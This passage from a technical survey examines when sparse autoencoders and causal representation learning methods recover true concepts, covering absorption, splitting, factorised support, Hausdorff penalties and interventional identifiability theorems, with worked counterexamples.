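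A better encoder doesn't solve the problem. Least squares assigns the direction a + 0.24b even to a unit that is active exactly when a is present, because b occurs in 27% of inputs with a and in 3% of those without it. The unit detects a perfectly, but using its direction to add a to an activation also adds some b.

Mixing can also result from allowing too few units to be active at once. The average number of active units per input is called L0, and SAE variants that keep only the K largest unit values set it directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that if K is smaller than the number of concepts present in some inputs, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error. Their theorem assumes orthogonal concepts and an SAE with as many units as concepts, no biases, and the same directions in its encoder and decoder.

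The proof tilts the direction of unit i slightly towards concept j, by an amount ε. Three kinds of input matter:

- Unit i is active and concept j is present, but the limit on active units excludes unit j. The tilted unit now reconstructs a little of j, so the squared error falls at a rate of 2mᵢmⱼ per unit of ε, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the sizes of the two concepts.
- Units i and j are both active. The error rises, but only in proportion to ε².
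- Unit i is active and concept j is absent. The error again rises only in proportion to ε².

For a small enough tilt the first effect outweighs the others, so training moves away from the correct dictionary.

The paper's worked example has one concept alone in 40% of inputs and both concepts in another 40%, and it allows one active unit per input. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.40, and a dictionary whose first unit mixes the concepts in a ratio of 60 to 40 has an error of 0.154. But the second concept never occurs alone, so the concepts form a hierarchy. The best solution is therefore the absorbing dictionary from above, which reconstructs every input exactly with one active unit.

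The theorem also predicts more mixing than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed in their toy SAEs. It requires only that the concepts sometimes occur together, so it applies even to independent concepts, and because mᵢmⱼ is always positive, it always predicts a tilt towards the other concept. In the toy SAEs, however, mixing vanished at zero correlation and was negative for negatively correlated concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the sign to the correlation, but this does not follow from their proof. A likelier explanation is that the toy SAEs had biases, which the theorem omits. A bias can reconstruct the average of whatever the active units leave out, so mainly the covariance matters, as in the one-unit example. The toy SAEs also limited the number of active units per batch rather than per input, which weakens the competition between concepts within one input.

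### Conditions that every optimal dictionary meets

The derivations so far compare a few dictionaries chosen in advance. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy under the L1 loss, whatever process generated the data. It assumes that each input gets the best possible unit values, even if a ReLU encoder could not compute them.

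His main condition concerns the values of the other units when one unit is zero. For two units i and j, let θ be the angle between their directions, and let r be the value of unit j divided by its average over all inputs. Then 1 − cos θ must lie within the range of r on the inputs where unit i is zero. The full version treats all the other units together and replaces the range with a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the observed points.

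The condition comes from adding a small multiple of unit j's activity to unit i's, or subtracting it. This changes the reconstruction by an amount that depends on cos θ. It may also make unit i's activity negative on inputs where it was zero, and then all of unit i's values have to shift up, which increases the L1 penalty. If unit j varies enough on those inputs, every such change increases the total loss.

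For orthogonal directions, 1 − cos θ equals 1. The results below apply the condition to the invented probabilities in the first section's table of dependence.

| Kind of dependence | Silent unit; other unit | Range of the other unit, relative to its average | Can separate orthogonal units be optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | cow; grass | 0 to 2 | Not ruled out |
| Correlation of 0.80 | cow; grass | 0 to 2 | Not ruled out |
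| Hierarchy | animal; cow | 0 only | No |
| Mutual exclusion | cow; camel | 0 to 3.3 | Not ruled out |
| Perfect co-occurrence | cow; grass | 0 only | No |

Correlation does not change the result. Cow and grass pass at 0.80, as they do when independent, because grass sometimes appears without a cow. In the hierarchy, the cow unit is always zero when the animal unit is, so the condition requires cos θ = 1. Separate units for a parent and its child can therefore be optimal only if they point in the same direction.

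Splitting and absorption both turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as "cow" and "animal other than a cow". Dorrell proves that such categories satisfy the condition if their directions are orthogonal and some inputs belong to none of them. If at least half the inputs belong to none, the categories satisfy it whatever their directions. He credits Chanin and colleagues with proving earlier, in 2024, that absorption lowers the loss when a child concept occurs only with its parent.

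A dictionary can pass the test without being optimal. For example, suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of inputs and occur together in 9.5%. A dictionary with a separate unit for each concept passes, because each concept sometimes occurs without the other. At λ = 0.1, however, its loss is 0.0195, which is higher than the absorbing dictionary's loss of 0.0165.

A related condition applies to concepts missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary has a unit for dogs but none for labradors, and labradors are always dogs, the dog unit must include part of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. The hierarchy therefore produces a mixed direction. A concept that varies widely while the existing units are inactive can be left out without affecting them in this way.

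Dorrell also gives a test for whether another unit would help. In the notation used here, it would if any input's reconstruction is off by a distance of more than λ/2. In the two-concept example, the penalty lowers each active unit by λ/2, so the reconstruction of an input with both concepts is off by about 0.71λ and another unit would help, even if the concepts are independent. A locally optimal dictionary that reconstructs every input to within λ/2 is also globally optimal.

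With enough units, every input can have a single active unit that points straight at it from the bias. This takes one unit for each distinct direction in which inputs lie from the bias. Ten present-or-absent concepts that can occur in any combination produce up to 1,023 directions, and concepts with graded values can produce far more. Splitting therefore doesn't naturally stop when the number of units equals the number of concepts.

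Changing the form of the penalty does not necessarily change this. A common variant lets the decoder directions have any length and multiplies each unit's activity by the length of its direction. Dorrell shows that this variant has the same optima apart from scaling, so any improvement from it must come from easier training.

To check the theory on a real encoder, he tested an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of about 14 million pairs of frequently active units violated the condition. Violations did appear when he applied the same SAE to other layers of the network, to French and German text, and to computer code. The theory seems to describe ordinary SAEs reasonably well despite its idealised encoder. But a single word on which the child is active and the parent inactive can be enough for a pair to satisfy the condition. Because the loss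 rules out strict hierarchies among the units, their absence from the dictionary doesn't show whether the network's own concepts form hierarchies.

### Recovery when concepts are extremely rare

If co-occurrence causes these failures, they should disappear when concepts almost never occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. In its model, each concept is absent with probability S, independently of the others, and all concepts have the same distribution. The SAE has no biases, no L1 penalty, and shared encoder and decoder weights. The concept directions must also have non-positive interference, meaning that no two form an angle of less than 90 degrees.

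Their Theorem 2 states that as S approaches 1, the true concept directions minimise the reconstruction error and the units equal the concepts, apart from order and unused units. This is because almost every nonempty input then contains exactly one concept. That concept's unit outputs its correct value, and the ReLU sets the other units to zero because their directions point away from the concept's direction.

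The theorem relies on concepts being independent as well as rare. If two independent concepts each occur in 10% of inputs, 5.3% of the inputs that contain at least one of them contain both. This share falls to 0.5% if each concept occurs in only 1% of inputs. But if each concept has an 80% chance of occurring when the other does, the share is 67% however rare they are. For dependent concepts, extreme sparsity does not produce the one-concept-at-a-time regime that the proof relies on.

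As Dorrell notes, the assumption about angles also limits the number of concepts to at most twice the number of dimensions in the layer, while SAEs are usually trained because a layer may represent many more.

Cui and colleagues claim in Theorem 3 that the solution is unique when there are as many units as concepts. A small counterexample shows that this needs another assumption. If four concepts point right, left, up and down in a two-dimensional layer, four units aligned with them reconstruct every input exactly, but so do four units rotated by 45 degrees, with two units active for each single concept. An L1 penalty would exclude the rotated units, because their activations sum to 1.41 for each concept instead of 1, but the theorem's loss contains no such penalty. The proof works out a case with two concepts and extends the conclusion to all cases without further argument.

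Theorem 1 states that, for concepts that are not extremely rare, the true directions remain a solution if the directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but that recovery can still fail. This is correct for opposite pairs. In one of the paper's examples, concepts with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so the activation contains only their difference, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The theorem does not hold as stated for polygons. With three concepts 120 degrees apart and four units, units pointing right, left, up and down reconstruct every input exactly, whereas the true directions shrink an input with two equally strong concepts to half its size. The paper's claim that recovery can fail still holds, because the wrong units can reconstruct the inputs perfectly without recovering the concepts.

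Cui and colleagues extend their model to hierarchies only informally. They treat a general concept such as "blue" as a sum of specialised ones such as "blue circle" and "blue square", and suggest that absorption occurs because specialised concepts overlap less and are easier to recover. This agrees with Dorrell's result about exclusive categories. Their proposed remedy, weighting the dimensions of the reconstruction error differently, is meant to reduce interference between directions and does not address dependence.

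### What more units, more activity or another loss would change

The failures respond differently to the choices that a user of SAEs can make.

| Failure | When it lowers the loss | Effect of adding units | What removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Units are scarce | Removes it, unless the concepts always occur together | More units |
| Splitting | Units are plentiful | Makes it worse | A different loss |
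| Absorption | One concept always or nearly always implies another | None, once both have a unit | A different loss |
| Mixed direction, from limited width | A correlated concept has no unit | Removes it | More units |
| Mixed direction, from a low L0 | Fewer units may be active than concepts are present | None | A higher L0 |

Merging and width-related mixing are true optima, but only when there are too few units. The two causes of mixing can also act together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that toy SAEs with half as many units as concepts still mixed the concepts, even at the best L0 setting.

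No single width suits every pair of concepts. At λ = 0.1, the pair that occurs together in 8% of inputs keeps exactly two correct units only if the most common concept without a unit occurs in about 0.5% to 1.6% of inputs. Merging gives a lower loss above that range, and splitting does below it. This range differs from pair to pair, so the same SAE can merge some concepts and split others.

Weakening the penalty reduces the incentive to split or absorb concepts but does not reverse it. At λ = 0, the correct dictionary and the absorbing one both reconstruct a hierarchy perfectly, so they have the same loss. The same happens in an SAE that keeps the K largest values, once K is large enough for every concept present to have an active unit. Selecting the correct dictionary in either case requires an additional assumption or additional data.

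## Identification from the support of the concepts

One assumption that can identify the correct units concerns only which combinations of concepts can occur, not how often they occur. For example, cows may stand on sand in one photograph in twenty or one in a million, as long as such photographs exist.

Write Sᵢ for the set of values that concept i can take, and S for the support. In symbols, the support is factorised if

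S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ,

so that any choice of individually possible values is also jointly possible. Independent concepts always have a factorised support, because their joint probability is a product, and a product of positive numbers is positive. The reverse does not hold, as the correlated cows and grass in the earlier table show.

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing independence with factorised support. In practice they require it only for each pair of concepts, because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many concepts. This is weaker than requiring it for all concepts jointly. For example, if a third concept is present exactly when only one of the first two is, each pair shows all four of its combinations, but only four of the eight triples occur.

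### The causal argument

Wang and Jordan (2022) derive the same condition from causality in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. They start from a definition by Suter and colleagues, under which disentangled concepts do not cause one another but may share unobserved causes C. Theorem 9 adds a positivity condition, which is that each concept can take any of its possible values whatever the value of C. Together, the definition and this condition imply that the support of the concepts is factorised.

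To see why, let C be the climate, and take two possible values, such as cow and sand. By positivity, each has some chance of appearing in any climate. The concepts are independent given the climate, so cows on sand also have some chance of appearing.

The argument relies mostly on positivity. The earlier example of pasture country and desert satisfies it because each region has some of both animals and both backgrounds. If pasture country had only cows on grass and the desert only camels on sand, the concepts would always occur together, although neither would cause the other.

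The theorem also holds in one direction only. If pasture attracts cattle farmers without keeping camels away, one concept causes the other, but the support is still factorised. Selective data collection can also remove a combination of values, so a support that is not factorised need not come from causation between concepts. In Wang and Jordan's example of a violation, a rabbit rules out the sea as a background. A check on the support can detect causal links like this one, which make some value of one concept impossible given a value of another.

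### A counterexample for nonlinear mixing

In the September 2021 first version of their paper, Wang and Jordan claimed that a factorised support is enough to identify the concepts under a general continuous mixing map. They considered two representations of the same data that were continuous functions of the observations, contained the same information, and each had a bounded, factorised support. According to their Theorem 11, the units of the two representations had to match, up to reordering and an invertible function of each unit.

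*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample using a construction from the older theory of nonlinear ICA. Two concepts are distributed uniformly over the square [−1, 1]², which contains a circle of radius c < 1 around its centre. A map fixes every point outside the circle and rotates each point inside it, at distance r from the centre, by the angle a(r − c), where a is any nonzero constant. The angle is zero at the circle, so the map is continuous. It is also invertible and sends the square to itself.

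With the values in their illustration, a = 3.6 and c = 0.9, a point halfway between the centre and the circle turns by about 93 degrees. There the first unit follows the second concept almost exactly, while outside the circle it follows the first. The new units are also uniform on the square, so assuming full independence would not have excluded them.

Wang and Jordan thanked Ghosh and colleagues and revised the theorem in February 2022. The revision mainly adds the assumption that each unit depends on the same concepts everywhere in the support. The twisted square violates this assumption because its first unit depends on one concept near the edge and on two near the centre. The assumption restricts the relation between two representations, whereas identifiability theorems usually restrict the process that generates the data. Ghosh and colleagues were not satisfied, because they found it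 unclear what the assumption means for that process or whether anyone could test it.

Another revised condition requires each unit of one representation to be an invertible function of every unit of the other, with the rest held fixed. Read literally, this excludes even a perfect match between the representations, in which the first unit of one does not depend on the second unit of the other. Wang and Jordan presumably meant the condition to apply only to pairs of units where one depends on the other.

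### Recovery under polynomial mixing

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, restricted the mixing map instead. The paper is mainly about interventions, but its Theorem 4 uses only observational data. It makes four assumptions about the process that generates the data:

- The mixing map g is a polynomial of finite degree, and its matrix of coefficients has full column rank. This makes g injective, so different concept values always give different observations.
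- The support of the concepts contains an open region, which means that the concepts take continuous values.
- Each concept has a lowest and a highest value, and all values sufficiently close to these two can occur.
- Each pair of concepts has a factorised support.

The learner trains an encoder and a decoder that reconstruct the data perfectly, with a factorised support for each pair of units. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as g. The theorem's statement omits this last requirement, but the proof uses it. The conclusion is that

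ẑ = ΛΠz + c,

where Π is a permutation matrix, Λ an invertible diagonal matrix and c a constant vector. This is recovery up to permutation, shift and scaling.

The polynomial assumption reduces the problem to a linear one. With one concept and a quadratic mixing map, the observations determine ẑ and ẑ² as polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must have degree one. The same reasoning shows that ẑ = Az + c with A invertible for any number of concepts, which rules out the twisted square. This argument needs no assumption about how the concepts depend on one another.

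The factorised support then has to show that A does not blend concepts. For two concepts whose support fills a rectangle, this takes only a comparison of areas. Shift and rescale the concepts so that they fill the square from −1 to 1. The linear map A sends this square to a parallelogram of area 4|det A|. The smallest axis-parallel rectangle around the parallelogram has sides 2(|a₁₁| + |a₁₂|) and 2(|a₂₁| + |a₂₂|). If the units have a factorised support, the parallelogram fills this rectangle, so

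|a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁| = (|a₁₁| + |a₁₂|)(|a₂₁| + |a₂₂|).

The right-hand side expands to |a₁₁a₂₂| + |a₁₂a₂₁| + |a₁₁a₂₁| + |a₁₂a₂₂|. The first two terms add up to at least the left-hand side, so the other two must be zero. Each column of A therefore contains a zero. Because A is invertible, these zeros cannot lie in the same row, so each unit is a multiple of one concept.

For example, turning a unit square by 45 degrees leaves its area at 1, but the rectangle around it has area 2. The output of the blended encoder from the first section, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), fills a third of its rectangle, as does the output of the best whitened encoder for a correlation of 0.80. These figures don't depend on how the photographs are distributed inside the square, so correlation makes no difference as long as some photographs lie at the corners.

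The same proof works for n concepts that fill a box. The volume of the image is proportional to |det A|, which by Hadamard's inequality is at most the product of the lengths of A's rows. The volume of the surrounding box is proportional to the product of the rows' sums of absolute values. A row's sum of absolute values exceeds its length unless the row has a single nonzero entry, so the image fills the surrounding box only if A just permutes and scales the concepts.

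Ahuja and colleagues give a different proof, which also allows gaps in the middle of a concept's range. If two units both give concept 1 a positive weight, then concept 1 must be near its minimum when the first unit is near its minimum, and near its maximum when the second unit is near its maximum. These cannot both happen in the same input, but they could if the two units had a factorised support.

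### Pairs are not enough for three concepts

This proof assumes that each unit can reach the extreme value it would have if all its concepts were at the most favourable ends of their ranges at once. A factorised support guarantees this for two concepts, but pairwise factorised support does not guarantee it for three or more, so the theorem as stated is false.

A counterexample with linear mixing is the solid whose corners are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and their negatives. Seen along any of the three axes, it looks like the full square from −1 to 1, so each pair of concepts has a factorised support. Now rotate the solid by 180 degrees around the line through (1, 1, 1). This leaves two corners in place and swaps each of the others with its negative, so the solid lands exactly on itself. The first unit after the rotation is

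ẑ₁ = −⅓z₁ + ⅔z₂ + ⅔z₃,

and the other two are similar. Every unit blends all three concepts, yet the units meet every requirement in the theorem.

The first unit could reach 5/3 if z₁ were −1 while z₂ and z₃ were 1, but that combination lies outside the solid. The theorem holds for two concepts, or for any number of concepts whose full joint support is factorised. The second condition is demanding, because with ten concepts all 1,024 combinations of extreme values must be possible.

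In simulations, Ahuja and colleagues first trained an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder and then fitted an invertible linear map that brought each pair of units as close as possible to a factorised support. The MCC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for independent uniform concepts, and between 0.59 and 0.73 for concepts that cause one another and lack a factorised support. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because independent uniform concepts also suit ordinary ICA after the first step. The first step also sometimes worked less well for the causally related concepts, with an R² as low as 0.72. In a test more relevant to dependence, a hidden coin flip usually placed two concepts in opposite halves of their ranges without excluding the other combinations, and Ahuja and colleagues again report a high MCC.

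The simulations also suggest that the rank condition is stricter than necessary. A cubic polynomial in ten concepts has 286 terms, so the condition requires at least 286 observed variables. The simulation had 200 and still reached an MCC of 0.95 with independent concepts.

### How much of the box must be filled

A linear version of this idea appeared much earlier in signal processing. *Bounded Component Analysis of Linear Mixtures* (Cruces, 2010) replaced the assumption that the sources are independent with the assumption that the convex hull of their support is a product of intervals. Only the hull matters, so combinations of source values in its interior may be missing.

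Tatli and Erdogan (2021), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, showed that the concepts can be identified even when the data doesn't include the corners, if the learner knows the shape that contains the concepts and stretches the units as far as this shape allows. The shape can be any of a large class of polytopes. For example, it can be a box in which each concept ranges from −1 to 1. Among the linear encoders A that keep the units in the same range, the learner then chooses the one with the largest |det A|.

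Suppose the convex hull of the support contains the ball of radius 1. If a row of A were longer than 1, its unit would exceed 1 at a point of the hull in the direction of that row. All rows therefore have length at most 1, so |det A| is at most 1. The correct encoder reaches this maximum, and for any other encoder that reaches it, A must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the hull also extends beyond the ball in every direction except along the axes, a rotated unit that blends concepts would leave the permitted range, so only permutations and sign changes remain.

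For two concepts, this means one can cut off the corners of the square as long as the cuts stay outside the inscribed circle. The data can then lack the most extreme cow on the most extreme sand without preventing recovery. If all four cuts touch the circle, the shape is a regular octagon, and recovery fails because rotating the octagon by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. Recovery fails for the same reason in the three-concept counterexample, where the solid contains the ball but touches it at (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), the direction of the blended unit above.

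Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, reached a related conclusion for linear autoencoders with nonnegative units and a penalty on activity. Such networks represent each source in its own units if the sources' support is sufficiently spread out, even when the sources are dependent. Dorrell's later condition for sparse dictionaries, described in the previous section, is similar.

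All of these results require linear mixing. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, allow any smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse but recover less. They assume that the density of each concept jumps at certain values, whatever the values of the other concepts. These jumps survive the smooth map and form a distorted grid in the data. From this grid one can recover which interval between jumps each concept's value falls in, but not where it lies within that interval. For instance, a unit for object size might distinguish small from large without measuring the exact size.

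### Hierarchies look like exclusive concepts

When some combinations are impossible, the support may not tell us what the concepts are. Let x be 1 if a picture contains an animal and y be 1 if it contains a cow. The possible combinations (x, y) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Now replace the first concept by x − y, which means "an animal other than a cow":

| Picture | Parent and child (x, y) | Exclusive concepts (x − y, y) |
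|---|---|---|
| No animal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Camel | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cow | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The map is linear and invertible, so a linear mixing of one pair is also a linear mixing of the other. Each description allows three of the four combinations. More generally, an invertible linear map with a shift can send any three points that are not on a line to any other three such points. The support alone therefore cannot distinguish a parent and its child from two exclusive concepts.

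This ambiguity underlies absorption, and the L1 penalty resolves it in favour of exclusive concepts. Assuming factorised support does not resolve it, because both descriptions violate that assumption.

### The Hausdorff penalty

To use factorised support in training, one needs a measure of how badly the units violate it. Both Wang and Jordan and Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance between the support S and the product S^× = S₁ × … × Sₙ. Since S lies inside S^×, this distance is

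d(S, S^×) = sup over u in S^× of [ inf over v in S of ‖u − v‖ ].

It is the largest distance from any recombination of unit values to the nearest combination that occurs. It is zero when the support is closed and factorised.

Roth and colleagues estimate it from a batch of inputs:

1. Encode the inputs and choose two units.
2. Combine each value of the first unit in the batch with each value of the second. A batch of 64 yields 64² = 4,096 recombined points.
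3. Find the distance from each recombined point to the nearest original point, and keep the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat for other pairs of units and add up the results.

Suppose a batch contains a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand, and the units correctly encode animal and background as ±1. The recombination "camel on grass" is at distance 2 from the nearest original point, so the penalty is 2. Adding one photograph of a camel on grass reduces the penalty to zero.

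Working with pairs keeps the calculation manageable. Recombining ten units at once would give 64¹⁰ points, or about 10¹⁸. Ten units have only 45 pairs, and Roth and colleagues use 25 of them by default. But the pairwise penalty is also zero for the blended units in the three-concept counterexample. Wang and Jordan's score considers all units together. It rescales every unit to the range from 0 to 1, draws random points from the resulting cube and finds the one farthest from its nearest data point.

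An encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every input the same code, so the penalty can't be used alone. Roth and colleagues add it, multiplied by a weight γ, to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They also add it to the objectives of existing variational autoencoders, which still encourage independent units. In their experiments on image models, the penalty generally improved disentanglement scores.

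If the support is not factorised, minimising the penalty can favour the wrong encoder. For the animal and cow concepts, the missing corner is at distance 1 from the nearest possible combination. The penalty is also 1 for the exclusive description. But consider the units

ẑ₁ = x − ½y,  ẑ₂ = ½x + ½y.

The three pictures now have the codes (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and every recombination lies within 0.5 of one of them. The penalty falls by half, although the ranges of the units have not changed and both units are blends of the concepts. As with independence, enforcing a condition that the concepts violate steers training away from the correct solution.

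### Rare combinations, outliers and noise

Even when the full support is factorised, a single batch may not contain every combination of concept values. For two balanced binary concepts with correlation ρ, each of the two rare combinations has probability (1 − ρ)/4. The table gives the consequences for a batch of 64, the size Roth and colleagues used.

| Correlation | Probability of each rare combination | Expected number of each per batch | Batches with both | Batches with only one | Batches with neither |
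|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 64.2% | 32.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 2.2% | 25.3% | 72.6% |

A batch with only one of the rare combinations has the same support as a hierarchy, so the penalty favors the kind of blend just described. In a batch with neither, the concepts always occur together. A unit that encodes their difference is then constant, and the penalty is zero because the joint support of a constant and any other unit is the product of their supports. At a correlation of 0.90, most batches still favor the correct encoder. At 0.99, hardly any do, even if the whole dataset contains thousands of examples of each rare combination. At that correlation, batches would need about 1,500 examples for 95% of them to include both combinations, and the number of recombined points grows with the square of the batch size.

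Strongly correlated concepts with many possible values are harder still. To create correlated training data, Roth and colleagues rescale two concepts and draw them with a probability proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²). Every combination has positive probability. But with σ = 0.1, which they use in many of their experiments, and concepts scaled from 0 to 1, a combination where one concept is 0 and the other is 1 is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as one with equal values, so no training run will include it. The observed support is a band along the diagonal, so the penalty's benefit in those experiments, if any, cannot come from observing the corners on which the proofs rely.

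Outliers cause the opposite problem, because a single one can dominate the penalty. Suppose the codes of 63 inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, and one faulty input has its code at (3, 3), measured from the square's lower left corner. Combining the faulty value 3 with any ordinary value gives a point at distance 2 from the nearest original point, so the penalty is 2 instead of a small fraction. Roth and colleagues considered replacing the largest distance with the average. In this example, only 126 of the 4,096 recombined points combine a faulty value with an ordinary one, so the outlier adds about 0.06 to the average. But the averaged version scored lower on disentanglement in their tests, with 61.1 out of 100 on data without correlations, compared with 76.9 for the version that uses the largest distance. Averaging also weakens the signal from a corner that is truly missing.

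Wang and Jordan suggest replacing the maximum and minimum with quantiles, which makes the score depend on frequencies again. If we replace the distance to the nearest data point with the 5th percentile of the distances, a combination counts as present only if at least about 5% of the data lie near it. Two balanced binary concepts with correlation 0.90 then appear to always occur together, because each rare combination makes up only 2.5% of the data. A support-based method cannot determine whether an isolated photograph of a cow on a beach is an error or the example that separates the two concepts.

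Noise undermines the assumption itself. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if each unit contains some independent Gaussian noise, every combination of unit values has a positive density. The support is then the whole space, which is factorised for every linear encoder, including the blended ones. With finite data and little noise, the edges of the original shape may still be visible, but finding them requires a threshold below which a density counts as zero. The threshold has to be higher than the density of the noise and lower than that of the rarest real combination. Under strong correlation, there may be no such threshold.

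## Identification from interventions and multiple environments

Causal representation learning models the dependence between concepts by assuming that they form a causal graph, with an arrow from each concept to those it directly influences. A mechanism sets each concept's value from its direct causes, called its parents, and from independent noise. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sink and a mirror, which are different concepts but often appear in the same image. They consider two concepts distinct if someone could intervene on each separately, however strongly the concepts correlate.

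Data from changed mechanisms then replace the assumption of independence. The mixing map is the same in every environment, but an intervention changes how one of the concepts is generated. A soft intervention changes how the concept depends on its parents. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but still lets the concept vary, and a do-intervention holds the concept at a constant value. Most of the theorems below don't require knowing which concept changed or observing the same picture before and after the change.

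### A linear example

Suppose that farmers who keep cows also sow grass, so that the animal z₁ affects the background z₂:

z₁ = e₁,  z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Both concepts then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.80. We observe only the blends x₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and x₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂. The rows of the unmixing matrix are proportional to (2, −1) and (−1, 2), because 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.5z₁ and 2x₂ − x₁ = 1.5z₂. The task is to find these rows without seeing the concepts.

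Apart from a constant, the log density of the concepts is

−½[z₁² + (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.36].

The inverse covariance of the factors has one term per mechanism, and the inverse covariance of the data contains the same terms, written as functions of x. In an environment where the animal's standard deviation is halved, so that its variance is 1/4, the term z₁² becomes 4z₁². The other term stays the same, even though the variance of the background also changes. The inverse covariance of the data therefore changes by a matrix with rows (5.33, −2.67) and (−2.67, 1.33). Both rows are multiples of (2, −1), so the difference has rank one and gives the animal's row of the unmixing matrix.

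In another environment, someone sows grass at random, which makes the background independent of the animal. This perfect intervention replaces (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.36 with z₂². The old term involves both concepts, so the difference now has rank two, which in two dimensions doesn't single out a direction. But we already have a unit for the animal, 2x₁ − x₂, and the background is uncorrelated with it in this environment. Only multiples of 2x₂ − x₁ meet that condition, so we can recover the background's row too.

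### The rank argument for many concepts

Let rᵢ be the vector of weights that computes concept i's noise from the data, so that eᵢ = rᵢ·x. The inverse covariance of the data is then Θ = Σᵢ rᵢrᵢᵀ. An intervention on concept i replaces rᵢ with some other vector r′ᵢ and leaves the rest of the sum alone, so

Θ′ − Θ = r′ᵢr′ᵢᵀ − rᵢrᵢᵀ.

The difference has rank one if the target has no parents and normally rank two otherwise, however many concepts there are. Squires and colleagues also prove that it lies in the span of the unmixing rows of the target and its parents. This leads to a procedure for finding the concepts one at a time:

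1. Find the environments whose difference has rank one. Their targets have no parents, and the differences give the targets' rows.
2. Remove the directions found so far from the remaining differences. Any difference that now has rank one belongs to a concept whose parents the procedure has already found.
3. Repeat until every environment has a direction. This reveals which concepts are ancestors of which, and each row up to added multiples of its ancestors' rows.
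4. If the interventions are perfect, remove those multiples. The target's new term then contains only its own row.

The concepts can be recovered up to order and scale, along with the causal graph. The argument uses only covariances, so it works for Gaussian concepts, which ICA cannot separate.

One intervention per concept is enough to recover the concepts, and in the worst case it is necessary. Without the environment where someone sows grass at random, the pair z₁ and z₂ + cz₁ would fit the data for every value of c. With c = −0.8, the second unit would be the noise e₂, so the concepts would look independent.

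The kind of intervention matters too. If it changes only the size of the background's noise, the difference has rank one and gives the direction of the weights for e₂. The procedure then treats the background as a concept without parents and returns only the part that the animal doesn't explain, as ICA did earlier. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that if all interventions are of this kind, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

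Estimating the differences accurately can take a lot of data. From a dataset of 90,000 lung cancer cells, Squires and colleagues selected those with ten mutations of one gene and those with its normal version. They fitted their method to these cells, then simulated data from the fitted parameters so that the true model was known. They report that the method recovered this model, but the simulations used between one million and 100 million samples, at least 11 times the number of cells in the full dataset.

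### Theorems for other models and mixing maps

Later theorems allow nonlinear mixing, nonlinear mechanisms or both. Buchholz and colleagues keep linear Gaussian mechanisms but allow almost any injective mixing map. They subtract the log density of the data in one environment from the log density in another. This cancels the term for how the mixing map stretches space, as in nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable, and leaves a quadratic function of the concepts with the same low rank as above.

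*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mixing linear but allows nonlinear mechanisms. The method uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. Intervening on one concept changes one term of the log density, so only the parts of the score for that concept and its parents change. A valid encoder makes the scores of the units vary as little as possible between environments. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) covers both linear and general mixing maps.

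*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) assumes no particular form for the mechanisms or the mixing. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) assumes polynomial mixing, as Ahuja and colleagues do for do-interventions.

| Theorem | Model of the concepts | Mixing map | Interventions required | What it recovers |
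|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal model | Linear | One perfect intervention per concept | Each concept up to order and scale; the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any continuous distribution whose support contains an open region | Polynomial | One do-intervention per concept | Each concept up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear causal model with Gaussian noise | Any injective differentiable embedding | One perfect intervention per concept | Each concept up to order and scale; the graph |
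| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Any causal model, under regularity conditions | Any smooth invertible map | Two different perfect interventions per concept, or one each if there are only two concepts | Each concept up to order and an invertible function |
| Varici and colleagues | Many nonlinear causal models | Linear | Perfect interventions on single concepts | The mixing map up to scaling; a valid causal order |
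| Zhang and colleagues | General causal model with a faithfulness condition | Polynomial | At least one soft intervention per concept | Each concept up to a blend with its ancestors; which concepts are ancestors of which |

The last entry in the final row follows the comparison of theorems in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*.

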